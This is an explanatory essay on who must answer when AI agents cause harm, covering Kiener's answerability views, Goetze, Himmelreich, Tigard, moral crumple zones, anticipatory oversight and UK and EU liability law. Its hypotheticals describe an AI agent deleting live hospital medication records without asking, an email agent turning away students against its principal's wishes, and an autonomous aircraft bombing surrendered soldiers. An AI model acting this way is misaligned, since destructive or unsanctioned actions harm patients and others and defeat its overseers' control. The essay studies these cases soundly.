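Kiener agrees with Champagne and Tonkens that people can make themselves responsible by saying so, but thinks this works only for answerability. Someone who takes answerability acquires a duty to explain their conduct to the people it harmed, which may bring further duties, such as apologising and preventing the harm from happening again. If a director told the family that she would answer to them for what the agent did, she would then owe them an explanation she had not owed before. She could do this before or after any harm occurred.

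Promises create duties in much the same way. The philosopher David Owens explains the power to make promises by what he calls authority interests. It is good for people to have some control over what others owe them, and anyone who accepts a promise can insist that it be kept or release the other person from it. The person who makes the promise also benefits from being able to give someone else this control.

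Kiener argues that victims have a similar "answerability interest". They want an explanation, and they also want someone to *owe* it to them. A developer that sends the family a report out of kindness can stop whenever it likes, but if it owes them the report, the family can insist on it or decide that they have heard enough. Either way, they have an active part in what happens after the death. The person who answers can also benefit by acting generously and repairing a relationship.

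His second argument relies on Scanlon's contractualism, which holds that a moral principle is correct if nobody could reasonably reject it. Watson had already defended the power to promise on this basis. Kiener thinks nobody could reasonably reject a power to take answerability either, provided it has two limits. It must not expose a faultless volunteer to blame, and it must exclude people with no connection to the harm, because their offers could insult the victims or distract them from the people they want to hear from.

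The power therefore belongs only to people who were involved in developing or using the AI system. Kiener suggests that an offer is worth more the closer the person was to the harm in time and space (proximity) and the more their contribution mattered (relevance). In the hospital case, the manager was closer to the harm, but the engineer who designed how the agent recognises duplicates may have made the more relevant contribution.

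Kiener rejects the objection that the declaration is unnecessary because the family's need for an explanation already obliges someone to give it. He answers that wanting someone to have a duty does not give them one. His neighbour might want him to be obliged to paint the neighbour's house, but that would not oblige him to do it. Even where a need does create a duty, a declaration can make the duty more definite. Someone who ought to help a friend move house might also promise to come on Saturday, and a declaration would similarly let the family know whom to call.

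Champagne and Tonkens describe people who take responsibility after a disaster as "martyrs", and compare them to a celebrity who asks to go to jail for the genocide in Darfur. The comparison is unfair to Kiener, whose volunteers must have been involved and offer only to answer questions, which is much less than going to jail. But Champagne and Tonkens also point out that there may be no volunteers. Kiener accepts that nobody can guarantee volunteers and that the gap may narrow only a little. He adds that a person can have a duty to volunteer if the harm is severe and nobody else could answer meaningfully, and that taking answerability in advance could be a condition of holding certain positions.

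The comparison with promising also suggests that the family should be able to turn a volunteer down, since a promise normally needs the other person's acceptance. Otherwise the developer could put forward its most junior engineer and treat the matter as closed.

A volunteer may also owe an answer they cannot give. If nobody could reconstruct why the agent deleted the records, a director who took answerability for the deletion could not explain it either. She could give the hospital's reasons for buying the agent, but she probably owed the family those reasons whether or not she volunteered.

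### The lorry driver

The British philosopher Bernard Williams described a lorry driver who runs over a child through no fault of his own. Williams used the case to discuss what he called agent-regret, the driver's particular sorrow at having been the one who did it. Kiener's *Strict Moral Answerability* (2024) uses the case to present the Lorry Driver Paradox, three claims about responsibility that are individually plausible but cannot all be true: the driver is not responsible for the death, he owes the parents an apology, and people can only apologise for what they are responsible for.

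Kiener's *Moral responsibility and artificial intelligence* (2025), a book built around the paradox, solves it by arguing that the driver is responsible in one sense, which Kiener calls strict moral answerability. Kiener's *AI and Responsibility* (2024) gives the test. A person is answerable for a harm if two clauses are true of them:

1. **Causation:** they caused the harm or contributed to causing it.
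2. **Obligation:** they already had a duty to guard against harm of that kind.

The lorry driver meets both conditions, since he hit the child and everyone who drives has a duty to guard against hitting people. He is answerable even though he fulfilled that duty. Kiener takes the word "strict" from the law and credits Duff with the idea that answerability can be strict. But a driver who shows that he was careful escapes blame, whereas a defendant under strict liability can be convicted even if he was careful.

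Kiener's argument for the test starts from the legal philosopher John Gardner's point that a reason does not disappear when someone fails to act on it. Someone who had good reason to take their children to the beach today, but could not, now has reason to do the next best thing, which might be going tomorrow or, if that is impossible, apologising. The driver cannot undo the death, so Kiener argues that the next best thing is to answer the parents' questions, which acknowledges that they have a claim on him. Calling the death bad luck and saying it has nothing to do with him would be callous and would add disrespect to what they have already suffered. Kiener presents this as the best explanation of what people expect of the driver, but concedes that the argument is not conclusive.

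Gardner's point supports the causation clause better than the obligation clause. By hypothesis, the driver drove as carefully as he should have, so he fulfilled his duty to take care and no part of it is left unmet. Kiener is right that the driver still fell short of what his precautions were for, but the reason he failed to satisfy is then the reason not to kill a child, which everyone has, including people with no special duty to prevent accidents. The obligation clause is still useful because it limits how many people have to answer, and some limit is badly needed.

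### The two clauses in the hospital

The table applies the test to the version of the hospital case in which everyone took care.

| Person | Contributed to the death? | Had a duty to guard against it? | Meets the test? |
|---|---|---|---|
| **IT manager** | Yes, by giving the instruction | Yes, because his job included protecting the hospital's data | Yes |
| **Engineer who let the agent delete duplicates without asking** | Yes, because a request for confirmation might have saved the records | Yes, because the product handled hospital files | Yes |
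| **Tester who approved the agent for sale** | Yes, if the tester could have stopped the sale | Yes, because finding dangerous faults was the tester's job | Yes |
| **Director who bought the agent** | Yes | Yes, because directors must look after patients' safety | Yes |
| **Nurse** | Yes, by giving the dose | Yes, because nurses must guard against wrong doses | Yes |
| **Doctor who changed the prescription** | No, because without the change the patient would have received the same wrong dose | Yes | No |
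| **Electricity company** | Yes, because the servers ran on its power | No | No |

The results for the doctor and the electricity company seem right, because the doctor had tried to prevent the wrong dose and the family has nothing to ask the electricity company. The nurse who gave the dose is the closest to Williams's driver. The nurse will probably feel terrible, and may want to tell the family what was on the screen even if nobody asks.

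Kiener also excludes people whose contribution never took effect. Suppose the manager's predecessor had left a clean-up program that would have deleted the same records at midnight. The agent deleted them first, so the predecessor did not cause the death and does not have to answer for it, though the hospital might still question the predecessor about the program.

Kiener holds that people who contribute to the same harm can each be fully responsible for it. If two assassins shoot the same man and either bullet would have killed him, each is fully responsible for his death. Kiener follows the philosopher Michael Zimmerman, who says that responsibility is not a pie that gives each person a smaller slice when more people join in. Tibebu and Shemtaga's completeness axiom does divide responsibility this way, because it requires shares to add up to 1.

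The case is harder if both bullets were needed, because each assassin then only partly caused the death. Kiener argues that each is still answerable for the whole death, because a death has no parts, so partly causing it is different from causing part of it. How much each assassin contributed depends on which theory of causation one accepts, but for Kiener this affects only how strong their duty to answer is. Whether they are answerable at all is a yes-or-no matter, and even a tiny contribution is enough.

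This makes the test too broad. Kiener assumes that everyone involved in developing or using an AI system has a general duty to guard against the risks that normally come with it. Imagine a contractor who spent a month grading answers from the language model inside the hospital's agent, two years before anyone sold it to a hospital. Her grades slightly influenced how the model behaves. If she shares the general duty, she meets both clauses and has to answer to the family.

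But Kiener argued that it would be callous of the lorry driver to walk away, and a contractor who has never heard of the hospital is not callous for going on with her life. So the clauses cover more people than that argument supports. The obligation clause would fit the argument better if it counted only duties that belong to a person's actual role and that they had some means of carrying out. That would exclude the contractor while still requiring the engineer and the tester to answer.

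### Too many people to ask

Even with a narrower clause, dozens of people can be answerable when a complicated AI system causes one death. Kiener therefore thinks that AI produces an abundance of responsibility, not the gap that people usually worry about. He sees this as a problem too, because holding everyone answerable would be impractical, but picking out a few people would be arbitrary and unjust.

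Taking answerability could help here. Many people find it hard to believe that a declaration can create responsibility out of nothing, and Kiener calls this the strongest objection to his earlier proposal. If the director was already strictly answerable, her declaration doesn't have to create her answerability. It permits the family to direct their questions at her, so they do her no injustice by choosing her over the others.

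The dilemma is less severe than Kiener suggests. He himself allows that some people have a stronger duty to answer than others and that it may be appropriate to approach them first. So the family would not be choosing arbitrarily if they started with the engineer who chose the default setting and the manager who gave the instruction. Holding everyone answerable can also be practical, because an independent investigator can take statements from thirty people and put the family's questions to those whose decisions mattered most.

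It also isn't unjust to ask one person first if the others will be asked later. Being asked is a burden, but a much lighter one than being blamed. It is unjust to stop before the others have been asked, for instance because an inquiry relied on the log alone. If the manager has to face the family alone while everyone else who met the test stays silent, he can fairly complain, even if every question the family asks is reasonable.

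### What "I did my best" is worth

Kiener thinks the lorry driver's answer can be very short when everyone knows he was not at fault. He may only need to say that he did his best and that the failure was beyond his control. The parents are entitled to hear this from him even if they already know every fact about the accident.

An engineer who tells the family "I did my best" is claiming that she knew what good practice required and did it. That claim can be false, so it isn't empty like the care robot's "I didn't mean to make you angry". The family can ask her what good practice involved, whether she tested the agent on records that differed only in their dates, and whether anyone suggested that the agent should ask before deleting a folder. An investigator can compare her replies with the test reports.

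The family also cannot know beforehand that they will get this answer. In *Are We Heading Towards a Post-Responsibility Era?* (2022), Kiener, like Duff, makes blame depend on the quality of the answer. He suggests that if nobody were answerable for harm by AI, people would lose a moral conversation. In the hospital case, such a conversation might let the family stop resenting an engineer who had been careful, which they could not reasonably do just because her employer said she had been.

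"I did my best" means very little in a letter that the developer sends to every bereaved family, or when it comes from someone who refuses to take a second question. Even when the engineer says it sincerely, it applies only to how she designed and tested the agent, not to the deletion, which she never decided on.

### Whether this is moral responsibility

That limit leads to a more serious objection. For Shoemaker, people are answerable only for what reflects the quality of their judgement, and the lorry driver's accident reflects nothing about his judgement. The driver does not endorse any reason for hitting children, and he has no grounds for driving differently in future. Shoemaker therefore says explicitly that the driver is not answerable. Some philosophers go further and think strict answerability is a contradiction in terms. *Strict Moral Answerability* responds to this objection.

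Shoemaker and Kiener agree about most of what the driver should do. Both can say that he should speak to the parents and that it would be appalling if he shrugged. They disagree about whether he is responsible for the *death* or only has a new duty because he was involved in it. People can acquire duties by causing things without being responsible in any deeper sense, like the dinner host who has to clean the kitchen. If the driver's duty to answer is like that, Kiener has shown that the driver owes the parents something, but not that he is morally responsible for killing their child.

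The family can demand an answer in either case, so this matters less to them than to philosophers, but it does matter for apologies. If a real apology requires responsibility, as Kiener believes, then on Shoemaker's view the nurse can tell the family how much she regrets what happened but cannot properly apologise for it. Most people would find that distinction hard to explain to the family, which is some evidence for Kiener's view but could equally be evidence that apologies require less than he thinks.

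Kiener also has a fallback position in case strict answerability is not really moral responsibility. There is no gap unless someone *ought* to be responsible, and he argues that strict answerability could remove the need for any further responsibility. Once people have a fair and workable way to demand answers from one another, he does not see what blame would add, except where the answers show that someone was at fault.

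This is persuasive about the hospital, where the deletion was a mistake and the death was an accident, but less so about Sparrow's aircraft, which in his example chose to bomb soldiers who had surrendered. The soldiers' relatives could hear a careful, honest answer from every programmer and officer involved and still feel that someone should be condemned for the massacre. Kiener is right that none of these people would be a fair target, but that does not show that the relatives are wrong to think something is missing. Strict answerability may therefore fill an answerability gap without filling an accountability gap.

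### Goetze on moral entanglement

Kiener's test depends on a person's duties, but Goetze (2022), in *Mind the Gap*, reaches a similar conclusion from a person's relationships. At a family dinner, a child angrily pours hot gravy into a cousin's lap. The parents did not do it, but people expect them to apologise, check that the cousin is unhurt and help clean up. If they only scolded the child, as a stranger at the next table might, they would seem to misunderstand something about being parents. People expect much the same of an owner whose dog bites someone.

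Goetze calls the relationship behind these expectations moral entanglement. It arises when we cannot tell where one person's agency ends and another's behaviour begins. The parents raised the child, and nobody can say exactly how much of the outburst is their doing. Goetze describes the lorry driver as entangled with his own past self, because he cannot help wondering what he might have done differently.

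Developers are entangled with AI systems in a similar way. They choose the training data, decide what to reward and judge when training is finished, so their intentions are part of the system even when it does something they would never have wanted. They are also in the best position to anticipate and correct its failures. Goetze concludes that they ought to take responsibility for the harm the system does, even if nobody can fairly blame them. This involves more than answering for the harm, and depending on the case, they might have to apologise, compensate the victims, explain what happened or change the system.

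On Goetze's account, entanglement is stronger when the connection is more central to who a person is, and only the stronger kinds create a duty. A parent usually has a duty to apologise for what their child does, whereas a citizen may only have some reason to apologise for a war crime their country committed.

This is a plausible description of families, but it has an odd result in the workplace. Suppose two engineers wrote the same part of the hospital's agent. One thinks of the agent as her life's work, and the other took the job to pay off a loan. If the strength of their duties depends on how important the connection is to each of them, the second engineer owes the family less. A developer could then reduce what its staff owe to victims by hiring people who don't much care about the product. On Kiener's test, both engineers owe an answer because guarding against wrong deletions was part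 of their job. Goetze could say that duties depend on the professional role and not on how an engineer feels about it, but that would make the two accounts very similar.

Goetze's account deals better with people who join an organisation after the harm. Suppose the hospital appoints a new chief executive a month after the death. She did not contribute to it and had no duty to this patient at the time, so she meets neither of Kiener's clauses. She was not involved in using the agent, so it is doubtful that she could take answerability either. Yet the family would expect her to answer them, and would be rightly offended if she said only that it was before her time. Goetze can explain this, because joining an organisation can give people reason to apologise for what it did and explain how it happened, even if they had no direct part in it. The new chief executive cannot offer the reasons for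 buying the agent as her own, but she can find the people who had those reasons and order them to explain, which the family cannot do.

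## What happens when a law or a company names who must answer?

A law can name a designated answerer, a person or body that must answer for what an AI agent does. A company can do the same in a contract or job description. This could spare a bereaved family months of finding out who in a hospital or software company owes them an answer. Taking answerability is voluntary, but a designated answerer may have had no choice about the role. The role can also involve more than explaining what happened, because some laws expose the designated answerer to punishment or make them pay.

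### The company behind a self-driving car

Under Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024, a car may drive itself on the road only if the government has authorised it and a company has accepted responsibility for how it drives. The company must have a good reputation and enough money, and must be able to keep the car driving safely and legally.

While the car is driving itself, the person in the driving seat commits no offence through the way it drives. If it runs a red light, the government deals with the company, and can fine it or withdraw its authorisation. The person in the seat is still responsible for things like insurance, and must take back control when the car signals them to. Their immunity ends when the time allowed for taking back control runs out.

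The company commits a crime if it gives the government false or misleading safety information, or withholds information it should have supplied. The maximum sentence is higher if the false or missing information concerned a danger that later killed or seriously injured someone. The Act also makes a nominated individual in the company responsible for the information it supplies, and that person can be prosecuted too. Prosecutors can prove the basic offence without showing that anyone could have foreseen a crash, and the penalties Cruise paid in the United States didn't require showing that either.

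Government inspectors will investigate incidents, and the Act says their purpose is not to establish blame. The company must explain itself to officials, but the Act gives an injured pedestrian no right to question the company. Under the earlier Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018, the car's insurer pays compensation and can then try to recover the money from whoever else was liable. In 2025, the government said it aimed to have the whole scheme in force in the second half of 2027.

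### A named executive in a bank

Since 2016, British financial regulation has required each senior manager of a bank to have a written statement of what they are responsible for. Parliament later extended the system to insurers and most other financial firms. If the firm breaks a rule in a manager's area, regulators can fine or ban that manager, but only if they show that the manager did not take the steps that someone in the post could reasonably be expected to take. In 2013, Parliament had passed a harsher version that would have required managers to prove they had taken such steps, but it repealed that requirement before it took effect.

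The case of TSB bank shows how the system treats an executive who trusts a supplier. In April 2018, TSB moved its customers' data to a new computer platform, and many customers lost access to their accounts. Regulators fined the bank £48.65 million in 2022. In 2023, the Prudential Regulation Authority, which supervises the safety of banks, fined TSB's former chief information officer, Carlos Abarca, £81,620. He had relied on the supplier's assurances of its own readiness without making sure that the bank checked them properly.

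Something similar went wrong in the hospital, but Abarca was senior enough to insist on better evidence. The hospital's IT manager may have had no say in which agent the hospital bought, so the director who bought it is a better comparison to Abarca. The written statement would stop that director from claiming that somebody else was responsible for the agent. It would not give the family a hearing, because a senior manager answers to the regulators.

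### Explaining and paying under EU law

Article 86 of the EU's AI Act gives people a right to an explanation of some decisions that an organisation makes about them based on output from a high-risk AI system on the Act's list. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects, and the person must think it harmed their health, safety or fundamental rights. They can then ask the organisation to explain the system's role and the main elements of the decision. Like the Act's duties on logs and incident reports, this right probably won't apply before December 2027.

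The family would get nothing from it even then, because managing disk space is not on the list and the hospital never used the agent's output to make a decision about the patient. The agent deleted the records itself. Article 86 suits cases where software recommends and an organisation decides, such as a bank turning down a loan because of a credit score. It works poorly for agents because people use them to avoid having to make each decision.

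The EU's revised Product Liability Directive is much more useful to the family. It treats software, including AI, as a product. The family would have to show that the agent was defective and that the defect caused the death, but not that the developer was careless. If the developer is outside the EU, the family can claim from a substitute inside it, such as an importer. The hospital could not use the directive to claim for its lost files, because it excludes data used for professional purposes. Member states must put the directive into national law by 9 December 2026, and it covers products that go on sale after that date.

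The directive also makes a defect easier to prove. Once the family has a plausible case, a court can order the developer to disclose relevant evidence. If the developer refuses, the court must presume the agent was defective. The court can also presume a defect or a causal link if technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the family shows that the defect or link is likely. The developer can defend itself by showing that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific and technical knowledge of the time, although member states may remove this defence.

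Evidence disclosed in court might reveal why the developer let the agent delete duplicates without asking. But the directive does not require anyone to justify that choice, and the developer could settle before disclosing any documents, in which case the family would be compensated without learning the reason.

In 2022, the European Commission proposed a companion law, the AI Liability Directive, to help people who sue over carelessness, including carelessness by organisations that use AI. It would have let courts order disclosure about high-risk systems and, in some cases, presume that a proven fault had caused what the system did. In February 2025, the Commission announced that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement. An article on AIhub describes the withdrawal and the delays to the AI Act as a retreat from accountability just as companies deploy more agents.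 That description is fair for claims against a hospital, which now depend on each country's negligence law, but claims against developers are becoming easier.

In the United States, the SAFE AI Act would make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties and place government evaluators inside AI companies. It was still a discussion draft on 4 December 2026, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet*. Its liability rule seems to cover companies whose systems AI agents broke into during tests, since those companies had bought nothing from the developer and so were third parties.

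| | Who is named | Must explain? | Can be punished? | Must pay victims? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Automated Vehicles Act** | The authorised company | Yes, to the government and its inspectors | Yes, including for false or missing safety information | The insurer pays first and may recover the money from the company |
| **UK rules for senior managers** | An executive | Yes, to the regulators | Yes, for not taking reasonable steps | No |
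| **AI Act, Article 86** | The organisation that used the system | Yes, to the person affected | Depends on national penalties | No |
| **Product Liability Directive** | The manufacturer, or a substitute in the EU | Only by disclosing evidence in court | No | Yes, even without fault |

### Moral crumple zones

A company that has to name someone may be tempted to name the most expendable person. *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), by the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish, describes how a person can end up with the blame even without being formally appointed to answer for the system. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. In a moral crumple zone, the nearest human takes the blame for the failure of a system they barely controlled, which protects the reputation of the technology and the company behind it.

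One of Elish's cases is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. A control room light suggested that a valve had closed, but it showed only that the system had sent the signal to close it. The valve was stuck open, cooling water escaped, and early accounts blamed the operators. Another case is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009. Ice blocked the speed sensors and the autopilot switched off, so the pilots suddenly had to fly by hand at high altitude. Accounts of the crash focused on their mistakes, although automation had left them with little practice at flying this way.

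A person in a crumple zone can still be at fault. The safety driver in the Tempe crash may well have been, but she took far more of the punishment than her share of control justified. The useful comparison is between how much blame someone receives and how much they could have done to prevent the harm.

The British immunity is meant to keep drivers out of this position. It would not have covered the Tempe driver, because a car does not count as driving itself under the Act if someone is watching the road in order to intervene at once. Handover is also risky. A person who has been reading for an hour may have to take control of a situation the car could not handle, and becomes liable again if they react too slowly. The Act tries to prevent this by requiring the car to give a warning the person can notice and enough time to respond.

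### What makes the role real

Naming the hospital's IT manager as its "AI responsibility officer" would not change what he knew or could do. To answer for the agent in more than name, he would need information, the authority to stop or change the agent, and a duty to the people it harms.

The IT manager needs the information before anything goes wrong. In *Shared Responsibility for the Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence*, Buddeberg (2026) argues that to take responsibility for an AI system's decisions, people must be able to understand a proposed decision, which requires knowing how that particular system works. They also need enough time and the knowledge to weigh the decision's moral and legal aspects. If nobody can understand why the system reached a conclusion, Buddeberg argues, the person overseeing it cannot justify that conclusion and can at best explain what people meant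 to achieve by using the system. The IT manager could still explain why the hospital used an agent, but only if someone had told him.

A person named to answer for an AI system needs authority both before and after a harm. Vallor and Vierkant describe an airline desk worker who could once have telephoned the operations department and argued for a stranded passenger, but who can now only read out what the screen shows. A designated answerer in that position can apologise but cannot promise that anything will change. The AI Act requires organisations that use high-risk systems to assign human oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and it requires the systems to let those people stop them. But the Act treats these overseers mainly as a safeguard against harm, and does not make them answer to victims afterwards.

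The laws in the table leave out the duty to victims more often than any other condition. An authorised car company and a bank executive both have information and authority, but they owe their explanations to officials. Officials can ask better technical questions than a family can, and can force a company to reply. But they have their own priorities, and may close a case once they are satisfied that the product is safe, before anyone has told the family why the hospital took the risk. A law could fix this with little added burden by requiring the named party to meet the victims or their representative and answer follow-up questions.

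### What an overseer can anticipate

Authority over an agent is of little use if nobody can foresee what it will do. In *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI*, Baum, Kiener and colleagues (2026) argue that an overseer can foresee enough. Their example is an agent that handles email for a professor who runs a research group. Approving every message would defeat the purpose of having the agent, but checking only general patterns would be too crude. The agent has a good reason for each meeting it declines, such as a slot already taken. Over a week, however, most of the people it turns away are students who want supervision, because they tend to ask at short notice. The professor would never have approved that pattern, but could not detect it from any single refusal.

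Baum and colleagues want the overseer to write down in advance what they call a normative agenda. It sets out the agent's purposes, the limits of what it may do, what it should weigh when the rules do not decide a case, and when it must stop and ask. The overseer later compares what the agent did with the agenda and revises the agenda. The hospital's manager could have told the agent to leave clinical records alone and to ask him whenever two nearly identical folders had different dates. He could have written either rule without foreseeing this particular deletion.

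This also gives Kiener, one of the paper's authors, a reply to Shoemaker, who holds that people cannot be answerable for a harm if they had no opportunity to respond to the reasons against it. Kiener distinguishes two kinds of opportunity. On the night of the deletion, the manager had no chance to notice that the agent was about to delete live records. But he had an earlier chance to take precautions against such deletions, and taking precautions is a way of responding to the reasons against the harm. The reply works well for a manager who configured the agent, but not for someone who was appointed after the agent was running or who had no access to its settings.

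The agenda also helps to determine who must answer for what. If the manager wrote a careless agenda or never checked the results, he may be to blame. If he wrote a good one and the agent didn't follow it, the developer must answer, since making the agent follow instructions was the developer's job. If the agenda was sound and the agent kept to it, the manager still owes the family an answer, but giving it does not expose him to blame. Baum and colleagues say that this closes the responsibility gap "on its accountability dimension", meaning that somebody always owes an account. There may still be nobody to punish, and they leave compensation as a separate question.

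They also insist that the people harmed keep the power to demand an answer even when the overseer cannot reconstruct what the agent did. The neglected students could therefore question the professor even if the agent had kept no usable record of its reasons.

Baum and colleagues recognise that an agenda can become "oversight theatre", in which an organisation files the right documents and changes nothing. They reply that the overseer remains answerable even if she has completed all the paperwork. This rule gives a professor who chose her own agent a good incentive to take the agenda seriously, but it could create a crumple zone for a technician whose employer chose the agent. Baum and colleagues would say that nobody should deploy a high-risk agent that people cannot properly oversee, and they doubt that current agents meet their conditions, but the technician cannot cancel the hospital's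 purchase. Baum and colleagues also admit that employers may restrict what an overseer can write into the agenda, and they limit their account to a single person in charge. British and EU law mostly names companies, so someone would have to extend the account to cover how a hospital or a car maker should answer as an organisation.

### Making Systems Answer

*Making Systems Answer*, a University of Edinburgh project, has tried to build such a connection between organisations and the people they harm. It brought together philosophers, lawyers and computer scientists for a planned 30 months from January 2022.

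Its theory comes from Vallor and Vierkant, who see holding people responsible as a way to make them better at being responsible. They use "answerability" broadly, to include apology, remedy and reform as well as giving reasons. Suppose someone borrows a friend's car, parks it safely, and sees a passing driver scrape it. The borrower did not do the damage but still has to tell the friend what happened, and perhaps help with the police report. Doing so helps the borrower learn to be trustworthy. By the same reasoning, an organisation should choose a designated answerer who can learn from what victims say and act on it, rather than a spokesperson who handles complaints for every department and would learn very little about managing servers.

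The project also designed software to act as an intermediary between the two sides. *Answerability by Design in Sociotechnical Systems* (Keküllüoğlu, Hatherall and colleagues, 2023) starts from the real case of Kathryn, a woman with endometriosis whose hospital stopped giving her opioid painkillers without telling her why. A program had given her a high risk score for addiction because it counted her pets' prescriptions as hers. The hospital had bought the program from another company, which received data from pharmacies, the state and other providers, so she could not tell who should answer her.

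The software, which they call a mediator agent, would take someone like Kathryn through three stages:

1. **Explanation.** It gives the reasons for the decision, and she can challenge any that rest on wrong information. If it does not know a reason, it asks the relevant person in the organisation, using a list of roles that the organisation has supplied.
2. **Action update.** She can ask the organisation to change the decision. People on both sides settle this, with the software passing messages between them.
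3. **Remedy.** The organisation can offer money, for example, or a promise to change the algorithm, and she can accept or refuse.

Keküllüoğlu and colleagues built a simple chatbot to demonstrate the idea. In their example, Kathryn says that the prescriptions are wrong, the chatbot connects her to a staff member, and the hospital restarts her treatment. The conversation is hypothetical, although based on her real case, so it shows how the design should work but not that it has helped anyone.

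In the case of the deleted medication records, the second stage would come too late for the patient, and the software would move on to a remedy. The list of roles may be the most valuable part, because it makes the hospital decide before any harm occurs who can explain the purchase and who can explain the settings. But the hospital writes the list, and nothing in the software prevents the hospital from sending every question to a junior technician.

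*Exploring Stakeholder Perspectives on Autonomous Systems & Answerability*, by Hatherall, Keküllüoğlu and colleagues, reports early findings on what answers people want. The researchers held 12 preliminary conversations, 13 interviews and four focus groups of eight people each, one each from health, finance, government and the general public. Participants wanted to know how a system worked, why it did what it did and who else relied on it. In health, they asked whether their own clinician used it often and whether patients like them did. Participants would accept answers from the system itself when little was at stake, provided the answers were accurate and short and they could ask more questions. This counts against leaving the chatbot to deal with a bereaved family, though the design lets users ask for a person at any stage.

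The focus groups found answerability helpful only in some contexts. To trust a system, participants often needed to hear what the organisation would do in future and how it had built its values into the system, which an explanation of a past decision does not tell them. Professionals and members of the public also disagreed about what counts as harm. With 32 participants, the groups cannot show how common these views are, but the disagreement about harm is a practical problem for anyone named to answer. If the organisation's own staff decide what counts as harm, they also decide when anyone has to answer for it. A hospital could record weeks without pain relief as a data error, and a patient like Kathryn might never learn that the hospital had named someone to answer her.

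## Are the sceptics right that there is no responsibility gap?

Philosophers who doubt that AI creates responsibility gaps give different reasons. Some argue that a person is always responsible. Others think the problem is real but older than AI, or that it is harmless, or that "responsibility gap" is the wrong name for it. Any of these arguments might show that someone always owes an explanation for a harm, yet still leave nobody to blame. The hardest case for sceptics is the version of the hospital death in which the developer had tested the agent on thousands of copied records without a wrong deletion and the manager had followed an approved procedure.

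### Responsibility for taking a risk

The argument for gaps relies on the claim that nobody controlled what the machine did. Himmelreich (2019), in *Responsibility for Killer Robots*, grants that responsibility requires control but argues that commanders of autonomous weapons have enough of it. On his definition, a person controls whether something happens if there is an order they can give that meets two conditions:

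1. If they gave the order, it would happen, in this situation and in all relevantly similar ones.
2. If they did not give the order, it would not happen in any of those situations.

A commander who orders a drone to bomb a particular compound controls whether the drone bombs it. Suppose the commander instead sends the drone to patrol a large region out of radio contact, and it picks a target by itself. In similar situations it would have picked a different target or none, so the commander does not control that particular bombing. But the commander does control whether the drone is there, and therefore whether it puts people in the region at risk.

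Applied to AI agents, the argument is this:

1. People can be responsible for a risk they controlled, even if they did not control which harm came of it.
2. Whoever sets an AI agent to work controls whether others run the risk of its mistakes.
3. So that person is responsible for taking the risk.
4. So lack of control over the agent's particular acts does not create a responsibility gap.

Himmelreich supports the first premise with the example of a killer who switches on a machine that kills one of two captives at random. The killer has no control over which captive dies but is plainly responsible. Because the killer has bad intentions, Himmelreich adds a case without them. A mountain rescue commander sends rangers to save an injured climber, knowing the rescue is dangerous. The climber and a ranger die. The commander has to answer for the decision to try, even if it was a good one.

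This argument is sound, but its conclusion is modest. Himmelreich says the commander controls a broad outcome, in which the drone flies and either bombs some target or bombs none. That covers everything the drone could do once in the air, so controlling this outcome amounts to controlling whether the drone flies. In the hospital, the manager is responsible for leaving the agent to run. If the directors had ordered him to use it, he might not be responsible even for that, because Himmelreich's claim applies only to people with a real choice about whether to deploy the machine. The directors would then have to answer for the risk.

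A negligent or reckless decision would also make the commander blameworthy. Otherwise, Himmelreich says, blame depends on factors such as the commander's evidence and the duties of the role. His argument therefore closes the answerability gap for the decision to take the risk, but leaves a possible accountability gap when everyone was careful.

Military writers still answer worries about a responsibility gap by pointing to the commander. *Responsibility in Machine Age Warfare* (2026), from DKI APCSS, a US Defense Department institute, points out that human decisions under fire have always been opaque. It argues that AI can make responsibility clearer by recording which information the system considered and which options it rejected. It says that "an audit trail does not absolve a commander of responsibility" but supplies the evidence for holding the commander to account. That is true of a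 commander who ignored a warning on the screen, but if the record shows that the commander did everything properly, it is evidence that nobody is to blame.

*The decision no one authored*, an essay on a personal website, objects that human control can let investigators trace an outcome to a person who cannot answer for it. That person may have been able to intervene throughout but never have judged what the system should weigh. The essay argues that blaming them would be scapegoating. This objection is fair for a technician who signed whatever the software proposed because there was no time to do anything else. It does not apply to a manager who had the time and authority to think about clinical records and didn't. On Smith's view, we can ask him why he never considered them, and "it didn't occur to me" would be an answer, though a poor one.

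### Arguments from several senses of responsibility

In *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap* (2020), Daniel Tigard argues that writers who worry about gaps have too narrow an idea of responsibility. According to Oimann and Tollon, in *Responsibility Gaps and Technology* (2025), Tigard builds on Watson and Shoemaker, and sees responsibility as a set of flexible practices that people adapt to whomever they are dealing with. His argument can be put in three steps:

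1. Holding someone responsible can mean blaming them, but it can also mean demanding their reasons or judging their character.
2. When AI does harm and blame is out of place, at least one of the other practices is still appropriate.
3. So AI harm never leaves people without any way to hold someone responsible.

If the family cannot fairly blame anyone at the hospital, they can still require the manager and the engineers to explain themselves. That explanation is valuable, but, as Da Silva notes, closing one kind of gap need not close another. A family that wanted someone to blame would still have no one, even after a frank explanation. Tigard's argument rules out a gap in every kind of responsibility at once, but Sparrow and Danaher did not need to claim a gap that broad.

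Tollon (2022), in *Responsibility gaps and the reactive attitudes*, applies Shoemaker's three kinds of responsibility to AI itself. Current AI cares about nothing, so it has no character to admire or disdain. It also makes no judgements that it could regret, and it cannot show people too little regard because it cannot weigh their interests at all. Tollon concludes that people should treat AI roughly as they treat small children, who are exempt from blame, and that AI therefore does not undermine the practice of holding people responsible.

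The problem with Tollon's argument is its last step, from the claim that nobody can hold the machine responsible to the conclusion that there is no gap. That claim is also a premise of the argument for a gap, and Sparrow would happily accept it. Tollon still needs to show either that some person is responsible or that nobody ought to be. One of his examples suggests how he might show the second. A passenger named Liana has a drink spilled on her during turbulence. She has no reason to resent the person in the next seat, though she would if that person had smirked and poured it over her, and nobody thinks that the spill during turbulence leaves a responsibility gap.

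But the hospital chose to use the agent, whereas an airline does not choose turbulence. Somebody has to show that the hospital's choice was reasonable before the family can treat the deletion like turbulence. Tollon's own distinction between explanations and justifications supports this. He argues that an AI system can supply a technical explanation of its output, but a justification appeals to standards outside the system, and people have to provide it. Tollon also accepts that bystanders to a self-driving car accident may be angry and have no appropriate target for their anger. He denies that this is a gap in the strict sense, but thinks it matters for how well society functions.

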